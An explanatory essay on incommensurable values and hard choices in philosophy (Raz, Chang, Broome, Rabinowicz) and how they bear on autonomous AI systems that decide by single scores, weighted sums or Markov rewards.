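# Incommensurable values in autonomous AI systems that take over decisions from human judgment

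## What incommensurable values are, and what changes when a machine decides

Two values are incommensurable when no common unit measures amounts of both. Financial security and artistic pleasure are a familiar example, as are liberty and equality. People choosing between options involving such values sometimes find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good either, even when they know all the facts. They have usually decided these cases by judgment, one at a time. An autonomous system is one whose output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case, so it needs some rule in advance.

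The usual example comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, who published it in 1986. Someone would do equally well in law or as a professional clarinettist, and has to pick one. On reflection, neither path comes out ahead. It's tempting to conclude that they must be equally good, and the small-improvement test is a way of checking. Applied to Raz's case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes, the test runs like this:

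1. Compare the two careers as they stand. Suppose the verdict is that neither is better.
2. Improve one of them slightly. The law career now pays a little more and is otherwise the same, so it is better than the original law career.
3. Compare the improved law career with the clarinet. Suppose the verdict is still that law is not better.
4. Ask what would have happened if the original careers had been exactly equal. Anything better than one would then have been better than the other, and the raise would have decided the matter for law. It didn't, so the careers were not equal.

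Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, offers a reason for the verdict in step 3. The accountant's job already paid more than the musician's, so a raise of $500 a year need not change how the two jobs compare. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that people do make this combination of judgments.

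The improvement has to be large enough to count as an improvement. Chang runs the test on lemon sorbet and apple pie, adding whipped cream to the pie, and advises adding a second dollop and some cinnamon if the first makes no clear difference to the taste. A big enough improvement will usually settle the choice, as in Kozlovski's example of an accounting job that takes only ten hours a week. But Grant (2014) argues in *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis on how judges reason, that the range of cases in which neither option wins can be wide, so even a large improvement sometimes fails to settle the choice.

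A *hard choice* is one in which neither option is better than the other and the two are not equally good. Philosophers disagree about what explains hard choices. Some think no comparison holds between the options, some think the options are "on a par" (a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal), and others attribute hard choices to vagueness in the word "better".

### What a hard choice is easy to confuse with

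Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different ways. Raz applied it to the two careers themselves, and many philosophers still use it that way. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves the word for the lack of a common unit and calls two options "incomparable" when no positive relation of value holds between them, whether "better", "equally good" or any other. Chang's usage is safer because options can sometimes be ranked even without a common unit.

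The word "incommensurable" comes from mathematics, where two quantities can lack a common measure and still be compared. Greek mathematicians found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side, yet the diagonal is clearly longer.

Incommensurable values often give easy choices. Justice Scalia of the US Supreme Court complained that balancing interests in court was like "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". His comparison describes the lack of a common unit well, but it describes many actual decisions poorly. Grant gives the example of a massive loss of liberty in return for a marginal gain in national security. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, and nobody needs a unit of liberty to see why. In Chang's example, Mozart and Michelangelo may be impossible to rank for creativity, but Mozart is plainly more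 creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter. Music and painting are equally different in both comparisons, so the difference in kind between the values can't be what makes a choice hard, or both comparisons would be hard.

A hard choice also differs from a choice between equally good options. If two jobs are equally good, it is sensible to toss a coin, or to take whichever one adds a free lunch. In a hard choice, adding a free lunch to one job doesn't settle which to take.

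A choice can also be hard simply because the chooser is ignorant. Raz's chooser might not know how many orchestras are hiring, and finding out might end the difficulty. *Hard Choices* argues that ignorance can't explain every hard choice. You are the authority on which dessert tastes better to you right now, so there is no hidden fact to discover, yet you can still judge that neither tastes better and that adding whipped cream to one doesn't change this. Chang extends the point to weightier choices, such as severe pain for a week against a moderate headache for a year. A minority of philosophers hold that one option is always better, or the two are exactly equal, and that we just fail to see which. The dessert example is some evidence against their view, but it won't convince anyone who thinks people can be wrong about their own tastes.

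A person can also know all the facts but be unsure about the values. They may be convinced that there is a correct weight for money against music, but not know what it is. People can also disagree even though each of them finds the choice easy, as when the chooser's parents say law and the music teacher says clarinet.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a thought experiment to distinguish hard choices from uncertainty and disagreement. In it, all the experts on ethics agree, with complete certainty, about which values a machine should serve, and also that no single set of precise weights for those values is the correct one. Some choices are still hard, because several ways of trading the values off are permissible and they favour different options. Most real cases mix a hard choice with ignorance, doubt and dispute. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ.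 Research can remove ignorance and a vote can end a dispute, but neither makes one of Raz's careers better than the other.

### Better in what respect?

The claim "law is better than music" is incomplete until someone says in what respect. Chang calls this respect the *covering consideration*. The two careers are easy to rank for financial security, but they may be impossible to rank for the sense of purpose they would bring, or as careers overall. So whether a choice is hard depends on the covering consideration as well as on the options.

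Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 volume on the subject uses this to reject some stock examples of things that can't be compared. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, and cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. Sometimes the respect in which things are being compared doesn't apply to them at all, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Philosophers call that *noncomparability*, and it is rarely a problem for anyone making a decision.

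A person can make a hard choice easy by changing the covering consideration, and anyone who writes rules risks doing the same. Chang imagines someone choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. Pleasure is what matters, but the chooser can't tell how pleasant the wine glasses will be, and so asks which evening would be more novel. That question can be answered, but the answer justifies the choice, if at all, only as a choice of novelty. Similarly, a designer who can't rank treatments by how good they are for the patient can rank them by expected days in hospital. Every comparison will then have a clear result, but the designer will have hidden the original difficulty without resolving it.

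### The assumption that a hard choice breaks

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, normally starts from *Completeness*: the assumption that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Write A ≻ B for "A is better than B" and A ∼ B for "A and B are equally good", with the covering consideration held constant. Completeness is then the claim that for every pair of options A and B,

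A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ∼ B.

Let L be the law career, C the clarinet and L⁺ the law career with a raise. The test supplies these judgments:

- neither L ≻ C nor C ≻ L (step 1)
- L⁺ ≻ L (step 2)
- not L⁺ ≻ C (step 3)

Suppose that L ∼ C. Since L⁺ is better than L, and L is exactly as good as C, it follows that L⁺ ≻ C. That contradicts step 3, so L ∼ C is false. Step 1 already ruled out the other two possibilities, so none of the three holds between L and C, and Completeness fails.

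Someone who wants to keep Completeness has to give up something else. The inference in the middle uses transitivity, the principle that lets comparisons link up in a chain. *Hard Choices* rests the same step on the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. This is very difficult to deny, because without it "equally good" would not mean much. A defender of Completeness will therefore normally reject one of the judgments, in step 1 or step 3, and say that one career was better all along, or that the raise did make that career the better one and the chooser failed to notice.

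The assumption matters for a machine because it is true of numbers: given any two, either one is larger or they are equal. Suppose a machine scores Raz's two careers. If neither is to come out ahead, both need the same score, say 70. The raise then lifts law to 70.1, which puts it ahead of the clarinet and contradicts step 3. Giving the clarinet 71 instead keeps law with the raise from winning, but it makes the clarinet better than law even before the raise, which contradicts step 1. No assignment of single scores reproduces all the judgments.

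Many automated systems choose using such scores. An *objective function* is the formula that gives each option a single number, and the system picks the option with the largest number, or the smallest if lower is better. A self-driving car's objective function might combine terms for risk, comfort and progress along the route. A *weight* is a number in that formula that sets how much one value counts against another. With a higher weight on comfort, the car will choose a smoother ride even when it adds more delay.

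### A rule made before the case

A doctor with two patients and one free bed can look at both patients, hear what the nurses think, and decide. Nobody asks the doctor how many points of urgency equal one point of expected benefit. The decision doesn't reveal this exchange rate, because many different rates could lead to the same choice, and the doctor may not have one at all. Similarly, a driver who slows down behind a cyclist doesn't calculate how much risk a second of delay is worth.

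The drawback of this freedom is that two similar patients can receive different treatment from two doctors, or from the same doctor on different days, and it may be hard to say afterwards why. Human institutions have long used fixed rules to avoid this, sometimes with incommensurable values expressly in mind.

The applicant in *Evans v United Kingdom* (2007) had begun fertility treatment with her partner when doctors found pre-cancerous tumours and had to remove her ovaries. The couple separated, and he withdrew his consent to the use of their embryos, which a British statute of 1990 allowed either of them to do at any time before implantation. The Court of Appeal described the competing interests as "entirely incommensurable". The majority of the European Court of Human Rights accepted the statute, partly because an absolute rule gave legal certainty and avoided the "arbitrariness and inconsistency"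 of weighing such interests case by case. The dissenting judges thought that her interest weighed more. Grant asks why, if incommensurable interests called for a clear rule here, courts still balance interests in so many other cases.

So a rule fixed in advance can be a reasonable response to a hard choice. The 1990 rule gave each party a veto instead of weighing the wish for a child against the wish not to have one. But a scoring rule does weigh competing values, and it applies an exchange rate that somebody chose earlier to every case.

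People can set a machine's decision rule by writing it in code, choosing weights, or training the system on examples until it behaves acceptably. Wang's main example of weights is the software that plans a self-driving car's path. At every time step, it compares candidate paths and picks the one with the best weighted score for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, aiming for a car that drives reliably. According to Wang, no one claims that the resulting weights amount to a defensible ethical judgment. The rules that rank patients for donated organs also use weights, but committees debate those publicly.

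In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes technology that aids a human decision from technology that replaces one. A career app that reports how often people like you succeed in law is an aid, and you can ignore it. Chang's examples of replacement are the algorithms that decide which news people see on social media and those that banks have long used to determine who qualifies for a mortgage.

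Personal agents, the newest of these systems, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. Someone who asks for a flight home may get a cheap one with a night in an airport or an expensive one that arrives in time for dinner, and may never learn that there was a trade-off. The agent need not calculate an explicit score for each option, but the trade-offs its developers made between objectives during training shape what it does. This is a looser advance rule than a table of weights, since the agent can consider the details of the request and can stop to ask.

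Wang points out that ordinary software has never been able to recognise a hard choice either, and that people have let it decide things for decades without much complaint. Newer systems are often more general and less directly supervised. A bank can study and revise how its mortgage program handles one kind of trade-off, but a personal agent has to handle whatever trade-offs come up in its user's inbox.

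## Four accounts of options that are neither better nor equal

Suppose a personal agent compares two job offers for its user and runs into Raz's problem, in which neither job is better and a small raise in one doesn't make it better than the other. Philosophers have given four main explanations of these cases, and a minority deny that such cases exist. They disagree about whether the agent has missed a right answer and whether it may toss a coin.

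### Incomparable options

Raz's account is the simplest. He holds that law and the clarinet are incomparable as careers because it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, calls this the "determinate failure" of all three relations, because Raz thinks the claims are false and not just unclear.

Raz also has an argument that doesn't depend on the careers. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz explains this by arguing that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have that kind of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he thinks they have only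 chosen a different sort of life. Chang objects that incomparability then depends on which social conventions a person has joined. That may be so, but an agent that acts for married people has to deal with the conventions they live by.

A more damaging objection is that the step from "none of the three relations holds" to "the options can't be compared" needs a further premise. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this premise the *Trichotomy Thesis*: if two things are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality and wrongly conclude that two equally good apples can't be compared, and Raz may likewise have overlooked a fourth relation.

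It's also unclear how anyone could choose sensibly between incomparable options. *Hard Choices* discusses Raz's answer, which is that if a pear and a banana can't be compared, wanting the pear can make it reasonable to take it, even though the want isn't a reason that enters the comparison. Chang replies that if the want matters, it should have counted from the start, and the pear was better all along, while if it doesn't matter, bringing it in changes the question.

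Raz has an easier defence. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative from choosing one that is not worse than any. Incomparable options meet the second, weaker standard, so the chooser may take either. A machine could follow that standard too, provided it can identify which options are worse than others.

### "Better than" as a vague expression

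Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that "better than" is vague in the same way as "bald". A man can be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and no further fact about his hair would settle whether he is bald. Broome compares a standard career, which offers travel and adventure, with a range of secure careers that differ only in income, which varies continuously. At the top of the range, the secure career pays so well that it is better than the standard, and at the bottom it pays so badly that the standard is better. Between them is a zone where neither seems better.

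If the zone contains a single salary, Broome takes the secure career at that salary to be exactly as good as the standard. If it contains more than one, the career cannot equal the standard at any of them, because it would then be better than the standard at every higher salary and worse at every lower one. Such a zone must be either *hard* or *soft*. In a hard zone, which is Raz's view, it is false that the secure career is better and false that the standard is. In a soft zone, both claims are neither true nor false.

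Broome rules out the hard zone with the *collapsing principle*. For any options A and B:

If it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.

Suppose the zone is hard but has a blurred upper edge. At a salary in the blur, the standard clearly isn't better than the secure career, and it is neither true nor false that the secure career is better than the standard. But the principle then implies that the secure career is better, so the salary wasn't in the blur after all. A hard zone must therefore have sharp edges, with an exact salary at which "the secure career is better" switches from true to false, although nobody could detect it. Broome finds this implausible and concludes that the zone is soft.

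Much therefore depends on the principle, which Broome defends with an example. In it, Canberra names each new suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, and the candidates are Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is the greater of the two, but not false that Exe is. You would name the suburb after Exe without hesitation, and Broome thinks the choice could be that obvious only if Exe were greater.

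Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the principle dubious, and other philosophers have offered counterexamples. It's easy to construct one. Suppose Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, is level on points with a man who has a full head of hair, and the rules of the contest then add a point for being bald. It is false that the other man has the higher score, but it isn't false that Herbert has, because it isn't false that he is bald. The principle therefore implies that Herbert has the higher score, and so that he is bald, which contradicts his being a borderline case. If you had to give someone the prize, Herbert would be the safe choice, but being the safe choice doesn't make him the winner. Broome's suburb example seems to confuse the two.

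Defenders have tried to repair the argument or to do without it. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, weaken the principle to avoid the most common counterexamples. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, doesn't use it at all and argues that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases. This approach is attractive because we already need vagueness to explain words like "bald". Broome's own version has a further weakness, as Broome admits. A soft zone also has a sharp edge, between salaries where "the secure career is better" is true and salaries where it is not true. Broome calls this "the lesser of two evils", but it greatly weakens the complaint about Raz's sharp edges.

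Broome's account implies Completeness when combined with a popular theory of vagueness, on which a claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Broome thinks that every way of making "better" precise gives a full ranking. If he is right, "the first career is better, the second is better, or they are equally good" is true, even though none of its three parts is true.

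### Options on a par

Chang thinks the careers are comparable by a fourth relation, being *on a par*. *Hard Choices* explains this relation in terms of differences in value. When one dessert is better, the difference favours it, and when two are equally good, the difference is zero. Lemon sorbet and apple pie are delicious in such different ways that the difference between them isn't zero, yet it favours neither. Two essays with a grade of B can also be on a par, if one is original but badly developed and the other is solid but unoriginal.

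The chaining argument is meant to show that such a relation exists:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. (The small-improvement test supports this.)
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, here a very bad sculptor, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing from the last by a small change in one respect.
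4. If two very different artists are comparable, a small change to one of them in one respect can't make them incomparable.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, although none of the three usual relations holds between them. Some fourth relation must hold.

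People who reject premise 1 think that one artist is more creative or that the two are exactly equal. Their view comes up below. Premise 2 is very hard to deny.

Premise 3 can fail when small changes introduce a new value. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, the average income of the richest 1 percent of American households when the article appeared. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which might affect how good the career is apart from the salary. Chang replies that we can sometimes add a little of the new value to the lower-paid versions, so that it is present from the start. The argument also needs only one series in which the problem doesn't arise.

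Premise 4 has exceptions. Let (10, 9) mean that you have 10 units of welfare and I have 9, and compare it with (9, 10). Suppose that one person's gain can never make up for another's loss, so that an outcome is better only if someone gains and nobody loses. The two outcomes are then incomparable. But if your welfare in the second outcome rises by one unit, it becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change in one respect makes the pair comparable. Chang accepts this and limits the premise to values that can be traded off against each other. This is a bigger concession than it may look, because people often disagree about whether two values can be traded off, for instance a life and money.

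The best-known objection is to step 5, because small changes can add up. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, "comparable with Mozart" may be clearly true of Talentlessi, borderline somewhere up the series, and false of Michelangelo.

Chang points out that some arguments of this shape are good. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, however many times you do it. "Comparable" also doesn't seem to come in degrees as "bald" does, though Chang isn't sure that this is decisive. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the defence fails whether "comparable" is vague or precise. If it is vague, the argument looks just like the one about the heap. If it is precise, a follower of Raz can say that one small step does cross the line between comparable and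 incomparable, and premise 4 merely asserts the opposite.

Chang's main reply to the appeal to vagueness is that comparing Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's isn't a borderline case, because a coin toss can't settle it. If Jack has to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald", he could reasonably toss a coin, and if Jill put Herbert in the other pile, they would have nothing to argue about. But if Jack says that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo and Jill says that he isn't, they do have something to argue about. A defender of vagueness can answer that, for some vague words, it is worth arguing over whether they apply. Chang says that this would need a new theory of vagueness. That may be true, but parity is also a new theory.

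### More than one permissible ranking

One way to make a score less falsely precise is to replace it with a range. Joshua Gert proposed that one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang, 2005) shows a problem with this rule. Suppose a legal career is scored from 60 to 80, and a raise moves the range to 61 to 81. The two ranges overlap, so by Gert's rule the raise isn't an improvement, which is absurd.

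A looser rule treats an option as better if neither end of its range is lower and at least one end is higher. If the clarinet has a range of 60 to 80 and law has 65 to 75, and the raise moves law to 66 to 76, then law with the raise is better than law without it but still not better than the clarinet. Chang also has a counterexample to this rule. Apple, orange and pineapple juice may all be on a par. A mix of apple and orange might be better than either of its ingredients without being better than pineapple, and the same might be true of the other two mixes. Under the looser rule, three options on a par must have ranges that nest inside one another. A mix that beats the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges must then also beat the juice with the middle range, so the rule wrongly ranks one of the mixes above the juice left out of it.

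Wlodek Rabinowicz uses complete rankings where Gert used ranges. A ranking is *permissible* if it would be reasonable to have those preferences. The relations can then be defined by agreement among rankings:

- A is better than B if every permissible ranking places A above B.
- A and B are equally good if every permissible ranking places them level.
- A and B are on a par if some permissible rankings place A above B and others place B above A.

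Two rankings are enough to reproduce Raz's case. One puts law with a raise first, law second and the clarinet third. The other puts the clarinet first, law with a raise second and law third. Both put law with a raise above plain law, but they differ on whether law, with or without the raise, ranks above the clarinet. Three rankings can reproduce the juice case. If preferences can also have gaps, some options can be incomparable, meaning that no permissible ranking orders them either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts 15 possible relations in the full scheme.

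Hájek and Rabinowicz, in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021), treat commensurability as a matter of degree. If 95 out of 100 permissible rankings place A above B, then A isn't better than B, but it comes close. The phrase "on a par" leaves out this useful information. But if a system always followed the majority of rankings, its choices could be circular. For example, if the permissible rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A.

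If a ranking is permissible because it respects the real values of the options, then facts about value explain how the options compare, and the definitions only redescribe those facts. Chang makes a related objection to Gert, arguing that how two options compare is a separate matter from how a person may respond to them. Rabinowicz can accept that the definitions don't explain where value comes from, since they still show which combinations of judgments are consistent. The degrees have been criticized separately in population ethics, where their inventors used them against the "Repugnant Conclusion", the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and very happy one. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, argue that the degrees avoid this conclusion only "at great cost".

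This account is formally close to Broome's, since Broome could treat each ranking as a way of making "better" precise. But when the rankings disagree, Rabinowicz holds that it is false that law is better, while Broome holds that it is neither true nor false. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) shows that the two ideas can be combined, since it may be vague which rankings are permissible.

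### Two ways of denying the problem

Epistemicists hold that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but the chooser doesn't know which of these is true. This view is natural because comparing very different things is difficult and people often get it wrong.

Chang answers with the case of a committee that must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent so far. The members read everything the two have written, collect opinions from around the world, argue at length, and conclude that neither has shown more. They think they have good evidence for this conclusion and don't report being unsure. An epistemicist has to say that careful committees keep making the same mistake, and ought to explain why. Perhaps people who look hard for a difference and don't find one tend to conclude that there isn't one.

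Chang also has a more abstract argument. Suppose that at some salary the law career is exactly as good as the clarinet. Then fifty cents more a year would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar could take the career from worse to better, which is hard to believe. But an epistemicist can accept this and say that there is a sharp line we can't see. Broome also ends up with a sharp line, so it's hard to treat the objection as decisive.

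Donald Regan holds that, if we describe any two things fully enough, either one is better or they are "precisely equal in value". He goes further than epistemicism requires by also defending full commensurability, the thesis that a single common value ranks the options in every conflict. Someone could think that every pair of options has a correct ranking, but that different values determine the ranking in different cases. A single value also doesn't guarantee a ranking. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and if that is right, two pleasures might be impossible to rank even if only pleasure mattered. So epistemicism is the more defensible of the two denials.

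### What a designer should take from this

| Account | Is there a right answer to search for? | May the system toss a coin? | If it holds between A and B, and B and C, must it hold between A and C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparable (Raz) | No, though some options may be worse than others | Yes, among options that aren't worse | No |
| Vague (Broome) | No determinate one | Broome leaves this open | No |
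| On a par (Chang) | No | Chang says no | No |
| Several permissible rankings (Rabinowicz) | No single one | The definitions don't forbid it | No, though each ranking is consistent |
| Unknown ranking (epistemicists, Regan) | Yes | Only if the evidence is balanced and more research isn't worthwhile | Yes, for "better" and for "equally good" |

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that tossing a coin to choose between options is always "intrinsically" permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but never when the options are on a par. "Intrinsically" means on the basis of how the options relate to each other, leaving aside outside considerations such as saving time.

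The claim about uncertainty is too generous, because most uncertain choices aren't like Chang's choice between two black boxes. Suppose a mistake either way would be equally bad, and the agent is 70 percent sure that the first job is better. Choosing the first job will be right 70 percent of the time, and tossing a coin only half the time. If one phone call to the employer would settle which job is better, the agent should make the call.

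With vagueness, the permission to settle a choice arbitrarily depends heavily on ignoring the context. Chang notes that if taxes depended on who counts as bald, people could sensibly argue about where to draw the line. Broome is also more cautious about flipping a coin. When two Australians fall in the zone where neither is greater, he writes that "perhaps some other procedure would be right".

Chang's rule against tossing a coin between options on a par is difficult to reconcile with Chang's other work. Chang says that it is rationally permissible to choose either option, subject to one's other choices. *Hard Choices* calls it irrational to settle such a choice with a coin, but also says that a person may rationally "drift" into law because it is the path of least resistance. It's hard to see why drifting is acceptable and tossing a coin isn't. *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford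 student newspaper Cherwell, still contains both claims. The example of Jack and Jill doesn't help much. It shows that a coin can't settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, but one could still toss a coin to choose between a concert and an exhibition.

Repeated choices give a better reason for caution. Suppose the agent tosses a coin between law with a raise and the clarinet, and gets the clarinet. The next day it tosses a coin between the clarinet and law without the raise, and gets law. It has ended up with a worse job than one it could have had, which will happen a quarter of the time if the coins are fair. An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid this. But the same thing can happen with incomparable options, so it isn't a reason to single out parity.

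Chang seems most concerned that a person who tosses a coin gives up the chance to commit to one of the options. Chang thinks machines can't make such commitments. That is a good reason for the agent to ask its user, but it doesn't rule out tossing a coin when there is no one to ask and either option would do.

The last column of the table matters for how a system stores its comparisons. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, argue that parity would put a considerable extra burden on robots. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly improved Michelangelo, but the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. A system therefore can't infer that two artists are on a par because each is on a par with a third. Laitinen and Sahlgren think it would need training data about pairs, much as it would to learn who loves whom.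 They expect rival theories to be much easier to build into a robot if those theories keep comparisons transitive.

Most of the rival accounts have the same problem, at least for the cases that matter here. It arises from the judgments in the small-improvement test, so "incomparable" and "neither clearly better" aren't transitive either. Even an epistemicist has a version of it, because "I can't tell which is better" isn't transitive. Taking hard choices seriously creates the problem, whichever account is correct.

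The burden may also be lighter than Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, but a designer who knew ten permissible rankings could store those and work out every comparison from them. Finding the rankings is the difficult part. As Laitinen and Sahlgren point out, differences in a system's factual data are a poor guide to differences in value, because a first car may change someone's life while a tenth makes hardly any difference. Someone has to judge which option is better, or that neither is.

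## How a scoring rule puts different values on one scale

A system that gives each option a single score can't represent a hard choice such as Raz's, because even a small raise in one of the two careers would break a tie between them. It will give an answer for every comparison, including those where people who know all the facts find that neither option is better.

Values such as safety and punctuality have no common unit, but a score doesn't need one. The lack of a common unit is another reason people often object to scores, and it is a weaker reason than it looks.

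### When numbers can represent a ranking

A *utility function* u gives each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. For a finite list of options, a utility function exists if and only if the comparisons satisfy Completeness and transitivity. Numbers have both properties, so comparisons that lack either can't match any set of numbers.

When the comparisons have both properties, each option's score can be the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score can't be lower. If A is strictly better than B, A's score also counts A, which B's score doesn't, so A's score is higher.

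This method does not use a unit of measurement. Wang gives the textbook example of a shopper who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges were equally affordable. Economists give the first bundle a higher number without claiming to measure pleasure or any other inner sensation. If the shopper can rank every bundle, economists can assign scores to them, however different apples are from oranges.

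These scores record only an order, so 1, 2, 3 would do as well as 1, 50, 51. That isn't enough for a system that has to take risks. A self-driving car never picks an outcome directly. It picks a manoeuvre, which leads to various outcomes with various probabilities, and it needs numbers that it can average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what this requires. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the four conditions with fruit and chocolate:

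- *Completeness* applies to gambles as well as to sure things.
- *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence* means that mixing the same thing into both sides doesn't change a preference. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
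- *Continuity* means that there is always a break-even point. If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, then at some probability p, an apple with probability p and chocolate otherwise is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks every gamble in the order of those preferences. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Suppose we set chocolate at 0 and an apple at 100. If a banana is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of an apple and a 0.3 chance of chocolate, the banana must score 70.

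The four conditions therefore imply an exchange rate even between things as different as lunch and staying alive. If someone prefers lunch to no lunch, and no lunch to death, Continuity requires them to accept some tiny risk of death for the sake of lunch. Most people accept such a risk when they cross a road to get to a restaurant. The exchange rate comes from the person's ranking of gambles, so it doesn't require a unit of value to start with. Of the four conditions, a hard choice directly violates only Completeness.

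### Which goals fit in a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal called the *reward*. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, every goal can be understood as maximizing the expected total of such a signal. Bowling and colleagues tried to determine exactly which conditions goals must meet for this to be true.

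One approach treats a goal as a preference between *histories*, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of things the system observes and does. If the preference meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, each history has a utility. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a system with limited memory can't keep a complete record. The usual kind of reward, a *Markov* reward, depends only on the most recent step.

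A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any step t and put it in front of two histories, A and B. The condition is that doing so multiplies the difference in value between them by some number γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that, for every step t and history h,

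u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

and the average of u ranks every gamble correctly. They also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

Goals that break the fifth condition are easy to find. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one kind of example, roughly, a robot visits two rooms once each and has to turn in a different direction in each. "Left, then right" must score higher than "left, then left", so turning right in the second room needs the higher reward. But "right, then left" must score higher than "right, then right", so turning left there needs the higher reward too. The designer can fix this by letting the robot remember what it did in the first room. A failure of Completeness is harder to fix, because extra memory doesn't supply a missing preference.

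Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a goal expressed as a Markov reward must obey all five conditions. They add that such a reward can only encode goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. They are right about incomparability. But their example of incommensurability is a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which no common "currency" measures, and a person may still be able to rank the two without one. A reward excludes hard choices, but it can still represent a person who cares about many different things.

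The same distinction matters for a survey of research on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that were centrally about value alignment. Two of the researchers read each one. They found that:

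- 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values
- 90 percent treated values as measurable
- 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9 percent used principles
- 87 percent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

The choice of starting papers may have raised the 87 percent figure. All four are about training systems on human preferences, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into the usual way of doing that.

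As the shopper example shows, this framework doesn't commit researchers to *monism*, the view that there is only one fundamental value, although Smart and colleagues think it does. Their readers agreed on whether a paper was monist only 54 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for whether it used utility maximisation. The framework does commit researchers to Completeness. Researchers in the field mostly don't define values, so they are unlikely to have checked whether Completeness holds for them.

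### Weighted sums, priority orders and efficient sets

The theorems guarantee that a score exists when the ranking is complete, but a designer rarely has that ranking and usually has to combine measurements of several values instead. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use.

The most common method is a weighted sum:

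score = w₁ × safety + w₂ × timeliness + w₃ × energy saved.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale used to measure the value. If an engineer starts recording delay in seconds instead of minutes and leaves the weight alone, delay counts for sixty times as much. Once the scales are set, the weights determine how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. Wang describes one proposed rule for donated livers that ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. If the penalty were one point for every 50 miles, a patient 500 miles further away would need ten more points of urgency to rank equally with the nearer one, whoever the patients were.

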